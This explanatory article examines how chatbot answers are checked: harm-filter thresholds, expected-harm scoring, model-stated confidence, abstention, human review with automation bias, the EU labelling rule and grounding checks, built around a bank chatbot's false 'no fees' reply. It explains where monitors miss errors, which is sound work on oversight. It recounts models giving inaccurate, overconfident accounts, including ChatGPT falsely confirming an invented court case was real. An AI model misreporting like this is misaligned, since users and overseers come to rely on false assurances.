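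The names of the settings are also easy to misread. On Amazon's platform, "low" strength blocks the least, because it acts only when the classifier is highly confident. On Microsoft's, "low" flags the most but is labeled "Least restrictive", while "high" flags only the most severe content but is labeled "Most restrictive". The "Least restrictive" label may have misled the forensic engineering firm with the forklift records.

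The labels "low" and "high" can seem reversed, because a low threshold blocks more content than a high one. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* calls filtering at low, medium and high severity the "strictest filtering configuration". In the Windows tools, "low" also lets through the smallest amount of harmful content, according to Microsoft's *content moderation*.

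### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, and 0.1% of them are harmful. The check has a recall of 90% and also flags 1% of the harmless answers. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for any check:

- Of the 1,000 harmful answers, the check flags 900 and misses 100.
- Of the 999,000 harmless answers, it flags 9,990.
- Precision is 900 / (900 + 9,990), or about 8%.

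So about eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms, even though the check is right about 99% of the time. This happens because the base rate, the share of answers that are harmful, is low. If half of the answers were harmful, about 99% of the same check's flags would be correct.

Published results often come from tests with a very high base rate of harmful content. For example, the guard model Jev reached 97% precision on requests in a test set where 74% of the prompts were harmful. If only 0.1% had been harmful, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 1%. A bank's customers would probably trigger fewer false alarms than the test's safe prompts, which were deliberately alarming, but the published 97% still doesn't indicate what precision the bank would get.

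The table continues the invented example and shows how moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other.

| Cut-off | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 980 | 20 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 200 more harmful answers and adds about 45 false alarms for each one. Lowering it again to 0.3 catches only 80 more and adds about 500 false alarms for each. Whether the lower cut-off is worth using depends on what the harm is and what happens to a flagged answer. A company might accept annotating 500 harmless answers to catch one threat of violence, but not blocking 500 harmless answers to catch one mild insult.

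None of these cut-offs helps catch wrong prices. If 10,000 of the harmless answers contain a wrong price, a check with the 0.5 cut-off should flag about 100 of them. It flags correct answers at the same 1% rate, so a flag gives a reviewer no reason to suspect the price.

### A cut-off on expected harm

A classifier's score ignores how much damage an answer could do. François and colleagues note that the word "risk" usually covers both the likelihood of a bad outcome and its severity. Some designs therefore multiply the two:

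expected harm = probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that the money for a house purchase will arrive the same day. This has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a late payment would cost the customer $40,000, so the expected harm is $2,000. Another answer has a 60% chance of being wrong but would cost only $20, so its expected harm is $12. If the bank escalates answers with an expected harm of $1,000 or more, a person checks only the first answer, even though the second is much more likely to be wrong. That is a reasonable use of a reviewer's time if there are only a few such answers.

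Google's filters give each response one score for the probability of harm and another for its severity, but don't multiply them. By default, the API blocks the response if either score reaches the threshold. In Google's example of a blocked response, the probability of dangerous content is 0.95, which counts as high, and the severity is 0.43, which counts as medium. A filter set to block only "high" scores would still block that response because of its probability score.

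The either-or rule also catches text that is unlikely to be harmful but would be very harmful if it were, whereas the product of the two scores might be too low to trigger a block. Filters set in Google's web console lack this protection because the console uses only the probability score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, Google lists the default threshold as "off".

A threshold on the expected harm of each answer misses small errors, even when they add up to a large loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 customers get a false answer and each loses $20. The total loss is $200,000. But the expected harm of a single answer can't exceed $20, even if the software assigns a 100% probability that it is false, so every answer falls far below the $1,000 threshold.

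Lowering the threshold to a few dollars would catch some of these answers, but the bank would also have to escalate a large share of the correct answers that mention a price. A better method is to add up the possible losses from all the answers that make the same claim. If 10,000 customers have read that the account has no fees and each could lose $20, even a 1% chance that the claim is false gives an expected harm of $2,000, so someone would check the claim once for all 10,000 customers.

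This method requires the software to recognise the same claim in different wordings and estimate the probability that the claim is false. Estimating the probability is harder, because a harm classifier doesn't do that.

AI companies also use the word "threshold", with a different meaning, in their frameworks for catastrophic risk, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as whether it could give serious help to somebody building a biological weapon. The company tests the model as a whole, usually before release, and a model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. A model far below every capability threshold can still make false statements, such as repeatedly misquoting a bank's fees.

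### Asking the model how sure it is

A developer can ask the model itself for the missing probability, as a percentage with each answer, and escalate the answers below, say, 80%. This works for any question, needs no source document and adds only a few words of output. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that applications could use reliable estimates to send hard questions to a stronger model or a person.

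The percentage is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its answers are right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. There is no obvious reason to expect this. A model asked for its confidence generates the percentage as text, the same way it generated the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right.

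Models have some information about their own reliability. OpenAI's paper on hallucinations reprints results from a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After the first stage of training, the probabilities the model gave options A, B, C and D matched how often each was correct. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they want.

The paper also shows that good calibration doesn't prevent errors on facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training.

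Models also tend to be too confident when they have to state their confidence as a percentage. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, with a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

That nine-point gap would be easy to correct if it were constant, but it depended on how hard the questions were. Stated confidence was least reliable on hard questions, where a warning would have been most useful. On easy science questions, most models were less confident than they should have been. On one hard task, models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, given only the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They reported 34% confidence on average, but the true probability was about 10%.

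Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did much better on the lifespan questions. Across all difficulty levels, their average confidence was within a percentage point of their accuracy, while the other models were about 14 points too confident. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they had kept private. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average.

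Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, recent model, had the worst score, 0.367. Its confidence was usually either about 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question.

On this test, at least, the best models of early 2026 could therefore judge their own answers about as well as one careful person. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so part of that result reflects what the models know more than how well they judge their own answers. A bank that wants fast, cheap answers may well choose a small model, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters usually state close to the maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong.

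Researchers may be able to get a better confidence estimate from inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an estimate of accuracy from the model's internal calculations and adjusts the stated confidence to match it. This improved calibration four- to sevenfold, but it requires access to those calculations, which customers of a closed model normally don't have.

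Even if the bank's chatbot were perfectly calibrated, about 50 of every 1,000 answers it gave at 95% confidence would be wrong, and the bank couldn't tell which ones from the confidence score.

### Letting the model decline

A model that can estimate its own reliability reasonably well could decline to answer when it is unsure. OpenAI's researchers argue that this makes hallucinations avoidable, but that most tests still reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they review give no credit for "I don't know".

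The researchers propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if the model's confidence p is greater than the target t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The expected score is then 0.5 points at 95% confidence and −1 point at 80%, so the model should decline to answer at 80%.

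A year later, the incentives had not changed much. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four benchmarks and found that none rewarded a model for declining to answer. It also cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, that found errors in about 6% of the questions and in 57% of those on virology. If mistakes carried a heavy penalty, some models would lose many points for correct answers that a faulty answer key marked wrong.

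Some newer tests do penalise guesses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net score of 67, answering 79% of the questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 9%. So even the leading model still guessed more than half the time when it lacked the right answer.

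Gemini 4 Carbon was far more cautious, giving a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it failed to get right. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, came third on this measure with 8%, which fits OpenAI's argument that a model can recognize its limits without having much other knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate whether it has enough to answer. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

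For a company like the bank, the more relevant test is whether a chatbot declines to answer when its documents don't contain the answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) gave three commercial RAG products the same 1,000 documents and asked each product the same 1,000 questions three times. The documents didn't contain the answers to 18 of the questions. Google's product answered those questions 98% of the time, OpenAI's 22% and CustomGPT.ai's 17%. Across all the questions they answered, the products were right 97% to 98% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy figure would not have shown this difference.

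The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but their results are mixed for its product. It declined 11% of all questions and had the lowest overall accuracy of the three products. In a third of its failures in earlier trial runs, it had found the answer but still declined to give it. With a penalty of 4 points for each mistake, OpenAI's product came first.

Google's product ran on a small Gemini model with minimal reasoning, so a larger model might do better. The product was also right in 33 of the 53 cases where it answered without support from the documents, because the questions concerned public facts that the model had learned in training. A bank's chatbot would be right less often. If a customer asked about a business account that the fee list didn't cover, the model would have to guess a price that probably wasn't in its training data.

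### The score of the bank's answer

The reply "A checking account with us has no fees" should score close to zero on any harm classifier, so it would pass even at the strictest settings of AWS, Google and Microsoft.

A cut-off on expected harm wouldn't stop the false reply either. The customer could lose $120 a year, so even if the software put the probability that the reply was false at 100%, the expected harm would be $120, well below the bank's $1,000 cut-off.

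The software doesn't have that information, so the bank might use the chatbot's own confidence instead. Because its source contains the words "no fees", the chatbot would be unlikely to decline to answer and might well report 95% confidence. The expected harm is then 5% of $120, or $6.

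## Human review

Watermarks, filters and risk scores all let through the bank's false reply about fees. A person could stop it by comparing it with the fee list. Whether that happens depends on which answers the company sends to its reviewers and what it gives them to check against.

### Which answers reach a person

Some companies have a person approve every answer before anyone receives it. Many doctors now reply to patients' messages this way, editing a model's draft before sending it. The doctor can check the draft against the patient's message and medical record. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending.

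If approving every answer would take too long, a company may send reviewers only the answers that an automatic check has flagged. The reviewer typically sees the answer, the name of the check and the score. A reviewer who sees "harassment, 0.72" is likely to focus on the tone, and may clear the answer without considering whether a price it quotes is correct.

A company can also have a reviewer check answers picked at random from its logs. The reviewer sees the customer's question and the answer, plus the retrieved documents if the software saved them. If it didn't, the reviewer has to work out which version of the fee list the chatbot used that day.

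Finally, people can review the answers that customers complain about. The complaints help reviewers find errors, but only those that customers notice. A customer who was wrongly told that an account is free will notice when the first charge arrives, but one who was wrongly told that it costs $15 may choose another bank without complaining, so nobody will review that answer.

| Design | What the reviewer sees | Which false answers reach the reviewer | Timing |
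|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The request and the draft, often with the underlying records | All of them | Before delivery |
| Review of flagged cases | The answer, the category and the score | Those that happen to trigger a check | Before or after delivery |
| Random sample | The logged question and answer, plus the sources if the software saved them | The same share as of all answers | After delivery |
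| Review after complaints | The customer's account and the conversation | Those that a customer notices and reports | After the customer has relied on the answer |

### What the reviewer can check against

OpenAI recommends that reviewers have the source material to hand, such as the notes behind a summary, and know the system's limitations.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much access to the source matters, although the reviewer was another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model checked drafts containing figures from companies' financial statements, some with a planted error, and could look up only a limited number of lines in each statement. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People might do better or worse with the same number of lookups, but they would probably also catch very few errors with none, because a wrong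 figure usually looks like a right one.

Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) argues that a token approval step is not responsible oversight, and that the people in charge need information, time and the authority to challenge results or suspend the system. If a reviewer at the bank can correct only one answer at a time, they will keep correcting the same wrong fee.

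### How many answers people can read

Suppose the bank's chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers a day and the bank reviews a random 1% of them, or 10,000. At three minutes per answer, the reviews take 500 hours a day, so the bank would need 63 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. To approve every answer in advance, it would need 6,250 people.

Three minutes is plenty of time to check a one-sentence answer if the reviewer already has the fee list open, but it isn't enough for longer texts. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, reviewing the 1% sample would take 750 hours a day.

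Companies often review only a small share of their models' output. In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI tool to help write 7,545 clinic notes. They completed a formal safety evaluation for 356 of the notes, or 4.7%, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*.

A small sample works well for finding errors that the chatbot repeats often. If 10,000 of the day's answers give the wrong fee, a 1% sample will contain about 100 of them, and the bank can trace the problem to its source. If only ten answers contain a particular error, the sample has about a 10% chance of including any of them.

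A bank that only wants to know its error rate can read far fewer answers. If 1% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within about 0.6 percentage points of the true rate. Reading the sample takes 50 hours, and the bank doesn't have to do it every day.

### Why flagged cases hide unflagged errors

Reviewing flagged answers is a more efficient way to find threats or insults than reading random ones, but not to find wrong prices. In the earlier invented example, a harm check flagged 10,890 of 1,000,000 answers, including about 100 of the 10,000 that contained a wrong price. Reading every flagged answer would take about 545 hours. Reading a random sample of 10,000 answers would take 500 hours, and the sample would contain just as many wrong prices.

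The reviewers' findings can also make the company too confident in the check. Because nobody reads the answers that passed, the findings measure the check's precision but not its recall. Retraining the check on the reviewers' verdicts may make it better at spotting insults, but it won't learn to spot wrong prices unless the reviewers label those too.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. In one version, officials review only the cases that an AI flags. In another, they also carry out ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with AI-flagged review alone and 25 with both kinds of review. When it flagged all the errors it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target with AI-flagged review alone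 and 27 with both.

So the combination with a mediocre AI did better than flagged-only review with a perfect one. These results are simulated and rest on assumptions about how well people correct errors, but the reason for the gap should apply to a bank too. A better classifier can't help with a kind of error it doesn't detect.

### Automation bias

Reviewers can also read a false answer and approve it. People tend to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of this bias in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

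Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the most relevant experiment for text. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulated inbox. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and another treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

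At least 65% of the physicians missed each of the four errors, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. The study is small and doesn't show how many mistakes the same physicians would have made writing replies themselves. But they were practising doctors doing a familiar task, and some of the errors could have seriously harmed a patient.

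The researchers suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, reviewers could become less careful as a chatbot improves. A bank's reviewers, for example, might see 99 correct answers for every wrong one.

An experiment with mammograms measured the effect more clearly, although it involved images rather than text. *Augmentation or erosion* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

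The effort needed to correct an error also affects whether people correct it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. Many review tools let reviewers approve an output with one click but require a written reason to reject it, which probably encourages them to approve.

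Other research is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In five of the nine, paid online workers did tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent among experts doing tasks from their own jobs.

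In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians worked from AI-drafted notes, one of which described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the physicians removed the false description, but the least experienced left it in. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. The researchers couldn't reliably tell these notes from those of physicians who worked without the chatbot.

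Reviewing a draft can be very effective when the reviewer already knows the facts. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

A bank employee who reads hundreds of strangers' conversations a day is probably more like the online workers than like a doctor writing up a patient. If the bank's reviewers missed 65% of errors, as many of the physicians did, they would find only 35 of the 100 wrong prices in the daily sample, and the bank would estimate its error rate at 0.35% instead of the true 1%. The bank could measure how many errors its reviewers miss by adding answers with known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch.

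### Showing reviewers the evidence

Several experiments have tested whether people catch more false statements when they can see sources. They generally do, but the improvement is often disappointing.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 US adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 78.2% of participants agreed with it. Agreement with wrong answers fell to 68.2% when the AI listed three sources, rose to 82.8% when it gave an explanation, and was 76.9% when it gave both.

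Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect who was more careful. The researchers also picked questions that most people get wrong, which makes the overall level of agreement look worse than it would on easier questions.

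In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of AI answers from 1 to 5. Some saw only the answers, some also saw three search results, and others ran a search themselves. Answers with major errors received an average rating of 3.01 from the first group, 2.65 from the second and 2.63 from the third.

People rated answers with minor errors 3.66 on average without search results and about 3.4 with them, so they still considered these answers more accurate than not. About nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer, so a lack of good information doesn't explain the ratings. The reply about the checking account is probably closer to a minor error, since it is fluent, on topic and wrong in one detail.

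Highlighting the suspect claim has a much larger effect. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), 90 people rated ten statements about a shop's website traffic, four of them false, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements, another also saw the program code behind them, and a third saw the steps of the calculation, with any error marked in red.

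| What participants saw | Average rating of false statements | Average rating of true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.63 | 1.11 |
| Statements and code | 0.03 | 2.40 |
| Statements and calculation steps, errors in red | −2.17 | 2.79 |

When shown no evidence, people rated the false statements slightly higher than the true ones. The red marks fixed this, but Law and colleagues had placed them by hand and every mark was correct. The experiment therefore shows that people believe accurate highlighting, but not how they would react to a tool that misses errors. The third group also trusted true statements more, so people might find a false statement that the tool failed to mark more credible because of the calculation next to it.

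Lower trust doesn't always lead to better work. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that matches each claim in an AI's answer with evidence from research papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited its text in much the same way. They liked the idea of checking each claim but had too little time, and they found the tool slow and complicated. A bank that gives its reviewers the fee list should also give them enough time to use it.

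### Reports and court filings that people signed

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report examined the computer system the government uses to penalise welfare recipients automatically. It contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to research that doesn't exist. In October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the fee. The corrected version of the report disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model from OpenAI.

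People at both Deloitte and the department had accepted the report. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, exposed it. One of the first things he noticed was that the report credited a law professor he knew of with a book whose title was well outside her field.

Readers often catch false statements because they happen to know the facts. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts reviewed a model's answers about research papers. Only one to three of them mentioned any given type of hallucination without being asked about it. Invented citation details mostly went unnoticed, although one expert caught an error because it was in their own name.

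Ars Technica counted 141 sources in Deloitte's original reference list and 127 in the corrected one. At three minutes each, one person there could have looked up all 141 in about seven hours.

Lawyers have made the same mistake in court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it supplied six court decisions that didn't exist. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

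A lawyer's signature on a filing is supposed to show that somebody has checked it, and lawyers risk fines and damage to their reputations if it is wrong. Filings with AI-invented material still reach the courts. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and has grown since. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, so no lawyer reviewed their filings. The database includes only cases in which a court addressed the invented material, and others presumably went unnoticed.

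Invented references have also reached scientific papers, even though authors are responsible for their reference lists. They are hard to count one by one, because a reference to a real publication may also be missing from databases, for example because of a typing error or an obscure journal. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) therefore measures how often references failed to match a real publication before language models became common, and treats the increase since then as a sign of hallucination.

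### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah reduces human review in stages as evidence accumulates. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

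The design limits the damage an error can do, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Before the strictest review ends, the design also produces a record of how often the AI is wrong. Deloitte's client and the judge in the Avianca case had no such record.

A review of 100 patients can't establish that errors are rare. If the AI made a mistake for 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no mistakes among the first 100. Finding no mistakes would therefore suggest only that the error rate is below roughly 3%. After 500 patients without a mistake, that limit would fall to about 0.6%.

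Those limits assume that the physician catches every mistake. If physicians caught only half, both limits would double. Because of automation bias, a physician who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may look less carefully at the next one. Having the physician choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice might guard against this.

The bank could review its chatbot's answers in similar stages. An employee could approve the first few hundred answers about fees, checking each one against the fee list, before the chatbot answered such questions alone. The bank would have to repeat some of these checks whenever it changed the model or the list, because the earlier results might no longer apply.

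### Human review under the EU's labelling rule

Since August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required organisations to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can leave out the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

The article doesn't mention fact-checking, but the European Commission (2026) calls it "a minimum requirement" in its guidelines of 20 July. The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the content by people with relevant knowledge. Spell-checking, automated review and quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the substance don't count as human review. The exemption no longer applies if a newspaper has a model make substantive changes to a story after the editor approves it.

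Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The European Commission also expects publishers to make the responsible party's identity and contact details easy to find. Legal responsibility gives somebody a reason to check the text, and the contact details let readers report errors, though neither makes the text itself more accurate.

The European Commission's own summary, a question-and-answer page called *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, is less clear. It mentions fact-checking as part of editorial control but not in its definition of human review, so a publisher who reads only that page might think an expert's general read-through is enough. The guidelines also aren't binding. *Part 1*, a briefing on the draft by the law firm William Fry, points out that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, though national authorities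 will probably follow the guidelines closely.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to having policies for human review or editorial control, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

Even on the strictest reading, Article 50(4) doesn't require anyone to check facts. A publisher can skip the review and add the label, and the article will comply even if it is full of errors. Breaking the transparency rules carries a fine of up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, but publishing a false statement doesn't break them.

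The rule also leaves out a lot of text. The European Commission excludes a consultant's advice to a client, although a report like Deloitte's would probably fall under the rule once a government published it. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user doesn't count as published, so the bank's reply about fees wouldn't either. The rule doesn't cover ordinary product descriptions either, unless they make claims about matters such as health or consumer safety. Article 50(4) therefore wouldn't stop the bank from having a model write the web page for its checking account and publishing the wrong fee there without a label or human review.

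## How an answer is checked against source documents

A bank employee with the fee list open can check the chatbot's reply in seconds, but few banks could afford to do this for every answer. A grounding check automates the comparison, provided the developer switches it on and supplies the list. The general procedure has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. For each claim, find the passages in the source documents that deal with the same subject.
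3. Decide whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or don't address it.
4. Combine the results into a score for the whole answer.
5. Compare the score with a threshold, and block, flag or correct the answer if the score is too low.

A product may merge some of these steps, for instance by giving one model the whole answer and all the sources at once.

### Splitting the answer into claims

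The chatbot's reply was "Thanks for asking! A checking account with us has no fees." The first sentence states no fact to check, and the second makes one claim.

Longer sentences are harder to divide into separate claims. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a tool that treats each sentence as one claim and requires the sources to support all of it. Google offers the tool with its search product, separately from the safety filters for Gemini. One of Google's test answers about the film *Titanic* includes the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The sources confirm that Winslet was in the film but not that Pitt was, so the tool counts the whole sentence as unsupported.

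A tool that split the sentence further would find one supported claim and one unsupported claim. This locates the error more precisely but requires more comparisons. Each piece also has to make sense alone. Software can't check "It was released in 1997" until "it" is replaced with the name of what was released.

### Finding the right passage

The bank's fee list has one line about opening a checking account and another about the monthly fee. A search for the line most similar to the chatbot's claim could easily return the first, because that line and the claim both contain the words "no fees" and "checking account". The check would then never compare the claim with the line that proves it wrong.

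With a list this short, the software can skip the search and use the whole text. AWS evaluates all of the developer's source text together. The software must search a longer source, such as a 300-page handbook. Google Cloud recommends dividing large documents into smaller pieces and attaching details such as the title or author to each. Its tool accepts up to 200 pieces of up to 10,000 characters each.

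### Supported, contradicted or not addressed

The third step is a standard task called natural language inference. A model receives two texts, here a source passage and a claim, and labels the relationship between them as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Entailment means that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Neutral means that the claim could be true or false given what the passage says.

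The line about opening an account is neutral on the claim that a checking account has no fees, because an account that is free to open may still cost money later. The line about the monthly fee contradicts the claim, so the check should treat the claim as contradicted, no matter how many other lines are neutral.

Microsoft built its detector for this task by giving a language model extra training in natural language inference, according to a post by kenarcher (2024) on the company's blog. Before that, some developers asked a general-purpose model whether an answer was supported by the source documents, but Microsoft says this missed too many unsupported claims.

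Even a specialised model can fail to distinguish a contradiction from a neutral passage. Microsoft's *Quickstart*, a guide to the detector, gives an example in which the source is a post by a bank employee who earns 10 an hour, and the answer gives the pay as 12. Most readers would call that a contradiction, but the sample output labels it "neutral" because the source doesn't mention 12 an hour. The detector flags the answer either way, so the label matters only to a developer who wants to treat the two cases differently, for instance by blocking contradictions but only annotating unsupported additions.

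### How combining the results can hide an error

The simplest score is the share of claims that the sources support. The chatbot's reply has one claim and the list contradicts it, so the score is 0. With a threshold of 0.7, the check blocks the reply. (A grounding threshold is a minimum, so the check acts on low scores, whereas a harm filter acts on high ones.)

Now suppose the chatbot gives a fuller answer about the account.

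| Claim in the answer | What the fee list gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a checking account is free | No fee for opening | Supported |
| Domestic transfers are free | No charge | Supported |
| International transfers cost 1% | A 1% charge | Supported |
| There is no monthly fee | $10 a month | Contradicted |

Three of the four claims have support, so the score is 0.75 and the answer passes. The software correctly identified the false claim, then averaged it with three true ones. One false claim in ten would score 0.9 and also pass, while one in three would score 0.67 and fail. These figures are illustrative and not a vendor's formula, but with any score that works like an average, an answer containing a wrong price is more likely to pass the more correct detail it includes.

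Google Cloud says its support score "loosely approximates" the share of an answer's claims that the source documents support. An answer about *Titanic* with one correct sentence and a false one about Brad Pitt scores 0.54, while a fully correct answer scores 0.99. Developers can also request a separate score for each claim, which would identify the false one.

A developer could instead judge the whole answer by its worst claim. This would reject the fuller answer, but also many correct ones. If the check wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, a correct answer with ten claims has a 26% chance of failing (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The bank could reject fewer correct answers by applying the strict rule only to claims that mention a price.

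### Amazon's contextual grounding check

AWS calculates two scores from the source text, the question and the answer. The grounding score measures how well the source supports the answer, and the relevance score measures how well the answer addresses the question. The developer sets a minimum for each, up to 0.99, because a minimum of 1 would block everything. If both minimums are 0.7, an answer that scores below 0.7 on either one fails.

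The second score measures relevance, because an answer can be well supported and still useless. In one of AWS's examples, a customer asks what a checking account costs, and the answer gives the 23.99% charge for late credit card payments. The source lists that charge, so the answer is grounded but irrelevant.

In another example, a customer asks about the transaction charge on a credit card, and the answer is again 23.99%. This answer is relevant but ungrounded, because the figure applies to late payments, not transactions. The chatbot made the same kind of mistake when it took "no fees" from the line about opening an account and applied it to the whole account, so its reply should get a high relevance score and a low grounding score. A cruder check that only looked for the answer's words and figures in the source would miss both mistakes.

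The relevance check is fairly lenient because AWS processes the text in chunks and counts the whole answer as relevant if any one chunk is. If the application displays the answer while the model is still writing it, the customer may read an entire irrelevant answer before the check flags it.

The check has two tiers. Classic, the default, is stricter and lowers the score even for conversational phrases, so "Thanks for asking!" could lower a correct reply's score. AWS doesn't support this tier for conversational uses. The Standard tier tolerates such phrases, allows for reasoning, and gives more consistent scores to answers that differ only in wording. To use it, the customer must let AWS process requests in more than one of its regions.

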